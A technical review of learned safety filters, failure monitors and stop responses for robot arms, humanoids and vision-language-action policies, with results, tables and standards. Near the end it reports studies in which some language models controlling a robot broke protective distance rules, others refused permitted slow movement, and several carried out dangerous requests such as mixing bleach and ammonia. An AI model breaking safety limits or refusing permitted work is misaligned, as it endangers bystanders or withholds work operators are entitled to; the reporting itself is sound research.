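Exact reachability solutions require equations of motion and are limited to a handful of variables. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaced the equations with a world model. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs of a Franka arm with an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 runs. In the other 300, a person used it to lift the bag, spilling Skittles in 150 of them.

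An encoder compresses the images from two cameras into a representation z, and the world model learns to predict the next z from the current one and the robot's action. Nakamura and colleagues then labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a small classifier to output a negative number for those and a positive number for the rest. This number is the margin ℓ(z).

The value and the safety policy come from reinforcement learning inside the world model. The learning program starts from a recorded observation, tries actions, and adjusts the value based on the predicted results, so training doesn't require the robot to spill more real sweets. World models that only raise alarms predict the result of an action, but this value also accounts for whether the robot could still recover afterwards.

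While the robot is running, the filter predicts the next representation ẑ under the proposed action and applies a simple rule:

- if V(ẑ) > ε, carry out the proposed action;
- otherwise, carry out the safety policy's action.

In theory the threshold ε could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the arm and note that a positive value can allow for numerical errors and delay.

A simulated task tested whether the value gives earlier warning than the classifier. A robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one run that ended with the blocks falling, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier registered a failure at step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

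### The bag of sweets

On the physical arm, the filter checked actions 15 times a second. An operator first controlled the arm through a virtual-reality headset. Without the filter, the operator could grab the bag's closed end, pull up sharply and spill the sweets. With it, the safety policy overrode the pull. The filter only slowed the arm when the operator moved the bag from side to side, and did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

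Nakamura and colleagues then used the same filter with two learned policies. They had deliberately trained the weaker one on bad examples, in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of the four spills with the filter were a single sweet. The stronger policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

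This is good evidence that the method works on a real arm, but 4 spills in 15 runs is compatible with a true spill rate from about 8% to 55%. The count also excludes runs where the policy failed to grasp the bag.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, it began to override the movement before anything fell, but too late to prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, but the world model had only learned how a Skittles bag moves.

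The world model can't predict a failure without some recorded examples. Spilled sweets don't hurt anyone, so they are safe to record. The same method might learn to avoid spilling hot coffee, because developers could record spills with nobody nearby. It would be much harder to apply to injuries.

### When the world model wrongly predicts safety

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how missing data can cause a safety filter to miss a hazard. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden areas. When they used the model to predict the result of driving into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

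Their reply, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several small networks learn to predict the next representation, each as a bell curve with a centre and a spread. The uncertainty score u is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the outcome is random but familiar, and u is zero. If each confidently predicts something different, u is high. The new margin is

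min{ ℓ(z), κ(θ − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and θ is a threshold from conformal calibration. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds θ. Because this margin goes into the Bellman equation, the safety policy also learns to avoid situations from which the robot would inevitably end up somewhere unfamiliar.

The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions for a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The last row uses a cruder uncertainty score that doesn't separate randomness from unfamiliarity.

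| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, cruder score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but intervened about five times as much as the ordinary latent filter. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, fewer ended in failure with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

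Disagreement between networks can miss a hazard if they all make similar predictions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone missing from the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low there, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. The recent errors set a radius around the next predicted representation, and the filter uses the lowest value it can find within that radius. In the slippery zone the errors grew, so the filter became more cautious and the car steered away in time. However, the filter can adapt only after it has observed an error. It starts each run at its most cautious, but a long stretch of accurate predictions makes it less cautious and therefore less prepared for a sudden hazard.

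### Doing without a world model

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, avoid these prediction errors by not predicting the robot's surroundings at all. Their filter scores each moment on whether the target object is visible, whether it looks familiar, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network weights the three according to the stage of the task, since the gripper is bound to hide the object during the grasp. The combined score h is negative if the task is no longer on course. A second network learns the lowest score still to come:

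Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γ Q(s′, π(s′)) }.

Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the policy's own next action, whereas reachability analysis would use the best possible action. A negative Q therefore means that the policy is heading for failure, even if a better action could still prevent it. To look for one, the filter changes the action in small steps, in the direction that increases Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or after ten steps.

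Ahmed and Begum got the failure examples from a digital copy of the scene, which they built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task, and about 40% of the runs failed. On a real arm, with objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each of two tasks, picking up a sweet and putting an object in a bowl.

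The improvement is too large to be chance, but at least one baseline figure is inexact. The reported 25.0% of 50 runs would be 12.5 runs. The tasks were simple, and the filter becomes unreliable when objects are outside the tested range. Its three scores also measure only whether the robot will complete its task, so none would fall just because the arm was about to hit someone.

TAIL-Safe detected failures an average of 410 milliseconds in advance. Its calculation takes 2.8 milliseconds, excluding image processing. Image processing runs only 10 times a second, so the scores can be a tenth of a second old when the filter uses them.

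### Changing the rule without retraining

Each of these filters learns a fixed definition of failure, but a user may want to protect the left side of a table today and the right side tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid. During training, the filter treats randomly chosen images from the world model's data as hazards, so it learns values for many possible hazards. The margin depends on how similar the current scene is to the user's image, and a threshold sets how much similarity is allowed. The user can change the threshold to make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it.

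An ordinary similarity score between the world model's representations was not good enough. In a driving simulation, it gave the filter a balanced accuracy of 76%, compared with 94% when an extra network first picked out the features relevant to failure. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden areas on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. The chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the time. The method works only for pictures like those in the world model's training data.

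In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) let the user write the rule, such as "avoid the milk box". The vision-language part of π0.5 encodes the rule together with the camera images and joint readings. They tested the filter on 50 simulated scenes per task, with simple scripted controllers that ignored the rule. The table gives the collision rate, followed by task success.

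| Task | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 76% / 100% | 46% / 60% | 46% / 40% |
| Wiping a table | 84% / 62% | 48% / 9% | 72% / 6% |

These collision rates are far too high for use near people. In the block task, the main cause must be the learned value or the safety policy rather than poor vision, because the filter did no better with exact positions from the simulator. The filter did respond to the rule's wording. The arm hit the object the controller was heading for 26% of the time when the rule named that object, and 74% of the time when it didn't. With objects that were new to the filter, the rates were much closer, at 52% and 60%.

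Both of these adjustable filters learned from hazards that can be written as equations. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the similarity labels from the positions of objects, and Tabbara and colleagues defined a collision by the distance between the arm and the obstacle. Tabbara and colleagues had considered using a vision-language model to identify failures instead, but the most accurate of the 11 they tested, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of the failures. Neither experiment shows that a user could add a rule such as "don't spill" after training.

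### Switching or searching

The robot in Tabbara and colleagues' simulations needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. Encoding the images and the rule takes about 42 milliseconds, and the networks that judge the action and propose a safe one take less than half a millisecond each. Switching directly to the safe action therefore takes about 43 milliseconds, which leaves 7 milliseconds for everything else. The scripted controllers take half a millisecond, but a VLA would need far more.

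Switching directly to the safety policy is abrupt because that policy ignores the task. In the main experiments, the filter instead generated and evaluated up to 200 candidate actions, then chose the safe one nearest to the original. This takes about 220 milliseconds, more than four times the limit. The simulator paused during the computation, so the delay does not affect the results above.

A real robot would have to keep moving or stop while it searched. If a hazard appeared just after the camera took an image, the slower method would need up to 0.44 seconds to respond at average computing times. A person walks 0.7 metres in that time. Direct switching at 20 steps a second would need about 0.09 seconds, during which a person walks about 15 centimetres.

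The search didn't make the robot clearly safer. With cameras, the collision rates were 46% for moving a block and 72% for wiping with the search, compared with 44% and 66% under direct switching. The search mainly helped the robot finish its work. When stacking three blocks, the robot succeeded 52% of the time with the search and 33% without it. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes another way to avoid hard switches. Its filter changes the policy's action only as much as safety requires, and a parameter sets how strongly the filter intervenes near the boundary.

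### When safe and unsafe states look the same

A safety filter can use only the information that its encoder keeps. A world model's encoder learns to make the next representation predictable, and it may discard details that matter for safety. If a safe state and an unsafe state then have the same representation, the filter can't distinguish them, so it must either allow the unsafe action or block the safe one.

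Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how much unnecessary caution this causes. They group recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken from similar representations. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. If 30 of 100 safe actions are in such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least those 30 to refuse every recorded hazard.

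Three representations were tested in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block was visible only in the camera images. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

| Representation | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
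| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder was trained only on safety labels. With its filter, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in contact with the walls or the block fell from 48% to 7%. The other two filters lowered that share further, to 4% and 1%, but largely because they kept stopping the ball.

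The overlap is only a rough guide to real filters, because they can make different decisions within a cell. It also depends on cell size. With twice as many divisions of the representation, the overlap fell to about 85% for the world model's own representation and 37% for the separate encoder's. The ranking stayed the same, but these results all come from one maze and one world model.

### What remains of the guarantee

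If the equations of motion, the current state and the solution are all exact, a non-negative value proves that the robot can avoid failure forever. A latent safety filter replaces all three with learned approximations, and nobody has shown how their errors combine. Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter has no formal assurance in practice. Even an exact solution would apply only to the world as the training data and failure labels represent it.

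Conformal calibration can still put limits on individual parts of the system, provided that new runs resemble the calibration data.

| Source | What the bound limits | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | How often UNISafe treats familiar situations as unfamiliar | Unfamiliar situations that it misses |
| Agrawal and colleagues | How often the similarity score misses a scene like the user's picture | Errors in the learned value |
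| Cao and Bansal | How often the prediction error exceeds the radius | Errors in the value within the radius |
| Mootz and colleagues | The chance of accepting a hazardous action | Repeated actions and new conditions |

Cao and Bansal's bound is also loose for short runs. With a target of 10% and an adjustment rate of 0.05, the bound for a 100-step run is 19 percentage points above the target.

Mootz and colleagues come closest to a statement about safety itself. If a backup action such as braking always works from the current state, a robot using their filter has at most a 2% probability of leaving the set of recoverable states at the next step. This limit applies to each step, so the risk accumulates over a run. About 17% of the recorded actions were hazardous, and accepting 2% of those gives a risk of about 0.34% per action. Over 60 actions, the risk would reach about 18% if hazards stayed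 equally common and mistakes were independent. The recorded actions were random, and the bound does not yet extend to actions that a planner chooses.

The 2% limit is also an average over all hazards. The filter that used the world model's own representation met the limit overall but accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, which its representation did not show. A household robot's filter could likewise meet a 2% limit while missing most of the hazards that involve a person's hand, if these were only a small share of the calibration data.

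## What should a robot do when its monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm protects people only if the robot then does something useful. In several of the experiments described so far, the researchers recorded the alarm and let the robot carry on. Stopping is usually the right response for a factory arm bolted to the floor, but with other robots, stopping can itself hurt someone.

### When stopping does harm

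Machine-safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brakes under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brakes under control but leaves the power on. All three leave an arm with joint brakes motionless. A walking humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. If its legs give way and its hips drop freely from 0.7 metres, they hit the floor in about 0.4 seconds. The robot may fall on a person who was close enough to trigger the stop.

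An arm carrying a tray may need to brake more gently than it can in order to stop safely. Suppose the tray holds a glass with a base 6 centimetres wide and a centre of mass 10 centimetres up. If the glass doesn't slide, it starts to tip when the tray slows by more than 9.8 × 3/10, or about 2.9 metres per second squared. The arm in the earlier examples brakes from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds, which is 3.3 metres per second squared, so the glass would start to tip. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would keep the glass upright, but it would take 0.5 seconds and increase the protective separation distance by 42 centimetres. The gentler stop may still be safer if the glass holds boiling water.

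The main problem for a driverless car is where to stop. A driver following at 60 miles an hour needs about 90 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared. A driverless car that halts in its lane just past a bend could therefore cause a crash, even if its alarm was justified. Pulling onto the shoulder avoids this, but it takes longer and may depend on the same sensors that caused the alarm.

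The table compares the main responses. The times start at the alarm and are rough, since they depend on the robot.

| Response | Time needed | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.3 s for the arm above | The robot needs power to balance, its load can tip, or it blocks traffic |
| Slow down | 0.2 s to go from 1 to 0.3 m/s with the same brakes | The robot stays longer in a place it should leave |
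| Back up | About 1 to 8 s | Someone has moved in behind the robot, or the mistake has changed the scene |
| Replan | 0.1 to 0.3 s for a new action chunk, 1 s or more with a language model | The new plan repeats the error that caused the alarm |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Under 0.05 s to switch, plus the manoeuvre | The controller cannot cope with the robot's present state |
| Call a person | Several seconds at best | The robot has no safe way to wait |

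A robot can combine these responses, starting with a fast one to gain time for a slower one. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes a humanoid for industrial safety patrols whose reasoning model took 0.72 to 1.23 seconds to choose a response, while fixed rules took less than 0.05 seconds. The robot therefore takes immediate safety actions while the model is still choosing.

The best response can also depend on what the robot is holding. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot with the pan still in its hand. Kim and colleagues would have the robot slow down, keep 1 metre from the child rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision, and put the pan down farther away. If it can't keep that distance, they would have it reject the plan or ask a person. This is only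 a thought experiment, and the robot would have to recognise both the child and the heat in time.

### CycleVLA

Two systems from 2026 make a VLA back up and try again. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that robots often fail between one subtask and the next. For example, a gripper may close beside a grape, and the robot then carries nothing to the plate. Their system, *CycleVLA*, therefore checks the scene shortly before each transition.

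Ma and colleagues retrain the VLA to output two extra numbers with each action, so that the system can detect when a transition between subtasks is near. One number estimates progress through the subtask, and the other signals that the subtask is finished. When estimated progress reaches 90%, the system sends GPT-5.2 images from two cameras and the list of subtasks. GPT-5.2 then decides whether the robot should continue or return to an earlier subtask. For example, if a grape has fallen on the way to the plate, the robot has to return to the grasp.

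The robot goes back by replaying its recorded movements in reverse. The VLA then proposes N = 8 action chunks, and the robot executes the one that is closest on average to all the others:

chosen chunk = the i that minimises (1/N) Σ_j d(φ_i, φ_j).

Here φ_i is the path the gripper would follow under chunk i, and d is the distance between two paths. If three chunks would move the gripper 10, 11 and 30 centimetres to the right, their average distances are 7, 6.7 and 13 centimetres, so the robot picks the second. Successful movements tend to resemble each other because the policy learned from successful demonstrations, so an outlier is more likely to be a mistake. The method won't help if most of the chunks contain the same error.

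On the standard LIBERO simulation tasks, a retrained policy based on OpenVLA succeeded in 89.3% of runs without correction and 95.3% with it. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera position, lighting and instruction wording, success with π0.5 rose from 65.0% to 86.0%. That gain includes the effect of retraining as well as backtracking. One of the largest gains, from 65.7% to 96.7%, came on reworded instructions, probably because a language model breaks the instruction into simple subtasks before the VLA receives it.

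GPT-5.2 also raised false alarms. When Ma and colleagues ended every run at the first predicted failure, the success rate fell from 89.3% to 79.7%, so GPT-5.2 must have flagged about 11% of the runs that would have succeeded. These false alarms did little harm when they only made the robot repeat a step unnecessarily.

In tests of three tasks on a real arm, the robot succeeded in 41 of 45 runs with CycleVLA and 36 of 45 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a harder test, a person moved or swapped objects just before the check, and the robot recovered in about 80% of runs. Ma and colleagues chose that moment because the policy often copes with earlier changes by itself. The test therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a fresh mistake, but not that the system would respond to a change halfway through a subtask.

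CycleVLA is far too slow to protect a person. In simulation on an A100 graphics card, an average run took 77 seconds, including 15 seconds for GPT-5.2's answers, 12 for proposing new chunks and 5 for moving backwards. Ma and colleagues say that correction adds about 30% to the ordinary running time, but by their figures it adds 72% on the A100 and 46% on a slower card. The 30% is closer to correction's share of the total running time on the slower card.

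### Backtrack

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, add a small failure detector like SAFE's to an unchanged VLA, without using a second large model. The detector estimates once per action chunk the probability that the run will fail. If this exceeds a threshold, the arm retraces its recent movements and the policy tries again. By default, the arm can retreat three times per run.

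The retreat either lasts a fixed number of steps or continues until the estimated probability of failure falls below a second threshold. At 20 steps a second, a retreat of 50 steps takes 2.5 seconds and one of 150 steps takes 7.5 seconds. The system records how the arm moved instead of what the policy commanded, because if the arm had been pressing against a table, reversing the commands would undo movements that never happened.

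The table shows the results on LIBERO-Long, another name for the LIBERO-10 tasks, with 2,500 simulated runs per policy in each condition.

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The robot had the same time limit in both conditions, so extra time does not explain these gains. The improvement for π0.5 is the least certain. Landeg and Tambe chose their settings using some of these runs, and in the runs they kept separate, π0.5's success rate rose by only 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6.

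On the shorter tasks, where the policies rarely failed, Backtrack helped less and sometimes did slight harm. Landeg and Tambe explain the trade-off with a simple formula:

change in success rate = cF − bS.

Backtrack changes the success rate by cF − bS, where F and S are the shares of runs that fail and succeed without it, c is the share of those failures it rescues, and b is the share of those successes it spoils. A better policy leaves fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil, so false alarms must be rarer for Backtrack to help. On one group of tasks, the policy π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time. If Backtrack rescued every failure there but spoiled 1% of the successes, the success rate would still fall.

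Poorly chosen settings can also make a robot perform worse. With a threshold of 0.90 and retreats of up to 150 steps, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long fell from 94.7% to 92.8%, which means over a third more failures. Landeg and Tambe suspect that long, frequent retreats used up the time the robot needed for its task. In a separate test on recorded runs, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 raised the share of failures caught from 80% to 96% but tripled the false-alarm rate from 2.0% to 6.1%.

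### What a robot cannot undo

Both methods assume the robot can undo its last steps, but they reverse only the arm's movements. A dropped grape stays where it fell, and the policy has to find it again. Reversing the arm is enough after a missed grasp, but not after spilled coffee or a broken glass. Ma and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and Landeg and Tambe say that Backtrack can't recover from a failure that has made the task physically impossible.

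The retreat can also cause damage. In the LIBERO experiments, Backtrack reverses the gripper's commands along with the arm's, so the gripper opens when the arm retreats past the point where it grasped an object. The arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, so it might release a full mug just off the edge of the table. Neither method plans a way back around obstacles. The path was clear a few seconds earlier, but a person may have reached into it since, so a safety filter would have to stay active during the retreat.

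### What the standards require

Industrial standards treat a protective stop as a safety function, which has to work even when parts of the control system fail. A safeguard such as a laser scanner triggers a protective stop, while a person triggers an emergency stop, for example with a red button. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, ISO's standard for industrial robots, covers both, along with normal stops, the performance of safety functions and the detection of faults in them.

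Earlier editions generally required safety functions to meet performance level d and category 3 of ISO 13849-1. Level d means the function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, and category 3 means no single fault may disable it. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the 2025 standards largely drop this blanket rule. Part 2 instead lists individual safety functions in an annex, with a suggested performance level for each. The European Union recognised both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive in September 2026.

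None of the learned monitors described so far is certified for this role. ReAP, one of the better ones, missed 22% of π0's failures in simulation. That figure isn't directly comparable with level d, which concerns faults in the control system rather than misread images, but a protective function has to handle both. Developers can avoid the problem by using a certified scanner for protection and the learned monitor only to make the robot more cautious.

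Humanoids fall into a gap between standards. ISO 10218 excludes mobile robots, and according to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must actively balance. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, so it was still some way from publication. According to DIN, the German standards body, the parallel European project began in January 2026. The draft covers industrial sites, so the finished standard won't apply to humanoids in homes.

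*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) gives an example of protective rules for a humanoid, adapting measures from ISO 10218-2 for a Unitree G1. The robot must move at no more than 30% of its maximum speed when a person is within 1 metre, and stop when the person is within half a metre. It must also stop if it loses its camera, because the camera is not safety-rated and the robot can no longer tell who is nearby. If its battery falls below 15%, it must start to sit down within 10 seconds, while it still has enough power to balance.

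Bajrami and colleagues then tested whether language models would follow these rules while directing the robot. The tests used written commands and invented sensor readings, in sessions of 100 commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, but GPT-4o-mini did so up to 13 times per session. When they shortened the conversation history to reduce computation, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 3.8 violations to 7.2. Some models also refused to move the robot at all when the rules allowed slow movement.

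These are small models, and newer ones may do better. But an ordinary program can enforce a distance limit every time if the sensor reading is correct, and it needs no cloud connection. Bajrami and colleagues therefore want ordinary programs to enforce the fixed limits and language models to handle matters like not handing someone a tool blade-first.

### What Google DeepMind relies on

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. The company's robot models are designed to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but it says this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

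In July 2026, the company released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that plans a robot's work and passes the movements to a VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. Parada (2026) says in the company's other announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, that the model does this by calling safety tools, and that stopping for people is a key requirement of collaborative safety standards.

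Neither announcement gives a response time or a stopping distance, and both refer readers to a separate safety report for details. Without those two figures, nobody can calculate how close a person may safely stand. Hansen and Xu give a timing result for a different task, finding the moment in a video when a key event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The average error was 0.96 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 1.5 metres. This suggests that the model alone shouldn't decide when to brake, although the error doesn't measure how fast the model notices a person.

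In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. The model's ability to stop for people is therefore an extra layer of protection, and whoever installs the robot still needs a protective function that works without it.

Google DeepMind also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, notes that passing such a test does not certify a whole system. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists ASIMOV-Agentic as a test of decisions to stop or continue, and lists other benchmarks for acting within a safety time limit.

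### Guardrails or training

A different approach is to train the policy so that it rarely triggers an alarm. A policy that keeps away from hands without a filter avoids the filter's delay and isn't pushed into unfamiliar positions. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) gives SafeVLA as an example of building safety constraints into a VLA's training. Google DeepMind has also trained models to reason about a robot's stated limits, such as how much it can lift. According to the project's web page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, this produced the best results so far on tests of whether models respect such limits.

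Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but argue that it cannot replace a separate guardrail. Their main reason is that, without a guardrail, nothing stops a trained policy's mistakes from reaching the motors. Training data also rarely include catastrophic accidents. A guardrail that every command must pass through can block a dangerous action whatever caused the policy to issue it, and engineers can test and update the guardrail separately.

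Recent experiments with language models support their doubts about training. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, control of a two-armed robot and asked for dangerous actions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or pouring ammonia and bleach into the same cup. The models' refusals of harmful requests in text did not carry over reliably to controlling the robot. However, these were general models, so the result is weaker evidence about policies trained specifically for physical safety.

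Guardrails are useful only if they fail in different situations from the policy. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of situations, and a guardrail would fail to catch one in 10% of situations. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through in 0.1% of situations, but if the guardrail fails whenever the policy does, the figure is still 1%.

Kim and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the policy, and as little training data as possible. They admit that this is hard when the guardrail is itself a large model, since large models are often trained on the same data. Large guardrails are also slow, so a simpler filter has to limit the robot to cautious actions until they produce a result.

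Many monitors developed since 2024 don't meet this standard of independence. SAFE, VLA-FAIL and Backtrack all read the policy's internal features. If the policy's image network fails to detect a hand, those features may contain no trace of it, and the monitor will then miss it too. A separate distance sensor could still detect the hand, although it couldn't tell a hand from a cushion.

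## Do alarms arrive while the failure can still be prevented?

Stopping, backing up and replanning work only until the last intervention time, which most experiments don't measure. VLA-FAIL's metric compares the alarm time with the maximum run length, and Liu and colleagues' main timing measures for ReAP compare it with the length of the failed run. Suppose a mug starts to slip 2 seconds into a run, the arm can still save it until 2.4 seconds, and it hits the floor at 3 seconds. Alarms at 2.3 and 2.5 seconds get nearly the same score by either measure, but only the first comes early enough to save the mug.

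To find the last intervention time, an experimenter has to return to earlier moments of a failed run and try something different. Three 2026 papers do this. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues) tests how late an emergency stop can still keep an object from falling off a moving tray. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues) tests how late new actions can still rescue a kitchen task. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues) looks for the last moment when a robot still has at least an even chance of finishing its task, either by carrying on or by making a fixed recovery movement.

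| | PREFAIL | CheckVLA | RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the measure | Latest intervention time | Irreversibility time | Recoverability horizon |
| Intervention | Emergency stop | New actions for the rest of the chunk | Carrying on, or a scripted recovery |
| What counts as prevention | The object stays on the tray | The task succeeds | The task succeeds at least half the time |
| Delays included | The robot's braking | Computing the new actions | None |
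| Tested on | Simulated and real arm | Simulation | Simulation |

These methods can give very different times for the same failure. If a box has slid to the edge of the tray, an emergency stop may keep it there, but the robot still hasn't delivered it. PREFAIL's measure is therefore the most relevant to preventing physical harm, while CheckVLA and RESCUE measure whether the robot can still avoid task failure.

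### The last useful emergency stop

In PREFAIL, a UR5 robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at the highest speed its joints allow. Only friction holds the object in place, so a sharp change of direction can throw it off. A run still counts as a success if the object turns but stays on the tray.

Shangguan and colleagues use binary search to find the last time step in each failed run when an emergency stop would still have kept the object on the tray. They replay the same movement and trigger the stop halfway between the start and the fall. If the object stays on the tray, they next try three quarters of the way through. If it falls, they try a quarter. Each replay halves the remaining interval, so a fall after 64 steps takes about six replays instead of up to 64.

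A program does the replays in simulation, but on the real arm, people have to put the object back and repeat the movement each time, which is slow. In return, the result reflects how the arm and object really behave when the arm brakes and the object slides. This result doesn't account for the time the monitor needs to process an image and raise the alarm.

The monitor watches the tray with two cameras. A segmentation model outlines the object and the tray, and a matching algorithm calculates how far the object has shifted and turned relative to the tray. A neural network combines these measurements with the images, the arm's position and speed, and its own recent estimates to give a risk between 0 and 1. In training, the correct risk is 0.5 at the last moment when stopping would still help and 1 at the fall, with a smooth curve in between. The monitor raises an alarm at 0.5. Removing the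 relative motion measurements lowered accuracy in simulation from 99.7% to 87.0%.

Under a stricter rule than most experiments use, an alarm that comes too late for a stop to prevent the failure counts as a false positive, just like an alarm on a successful run. The rule is sensible, but it makes recall misleading. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in all of 100 failed runs and no successful ones, and 50 of those alarms are too late. The late alarms lower its precision to 50%, but its recall is still 100% because they don't count as missed failures.

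The real dataset has 254 runs with five kinds of box, two of which held goods that could shift. The most accurate version of PREFAIL had 94.4% precision and 98.5% recall, averaged over ten splits of the data. Even if all its false positives were late alarms, it gave a timely alarm in about 93% of failures. This is an excellent result, but the task is much narrower than what most of the monitors above handle. Each test set seems to have had only 27 runs, and the same boxes probably appeared in training.

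Shangguan and colleagues also divide the time of the alarm by the time of the last useful stop. They consider a ratio of 1 ideal, because the robot then works at full speed for as long as possible. PREFAIL averaged 0.93 on the real arm. If the last useful stop comes 0.6 seconds into a movement, a ratio of 0.93 leaves 0.04 seconds, little more than the gap between two camera images. Processing the images could easily take that long. A lower ratio would be safer for protecting people.

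The robot can leave more time to prevent a failure by slowing down as the risk rises. In one real run, the box fell after about 0.86 seconds of a movement that should have taken 1.2 seconds. Shangguan and colleagues then adjusted the arm's speed according to the risk, from full speed at a risk of 0 to the minimum speed at 0.5. The arm delivered the box in 1.3 seconds, 0.1 seconds longer than planned. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. This single example doesn't show how often the method prevents a fall.

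### A baseline that flagged every run

Shangguan and colleagues compared PREFAIL with ten versions of FAIL-Detect, one for each pairing of five scores with two kinds of policy. All ten flagged every run, including the successful ones, so their precision on the real data was about 50%, roughly the share of runs that failed.

This was probably not a fair test. Xu and colleagues' method sets its threshold by conformal calibration, so with a 5% target, even with a useless score it should flag only about 5% of successes and miss most failures. A version that flags every success has a calibration problem, perhaps because the calibration runs differed from the test runs or because there was a mistake in the set-up.

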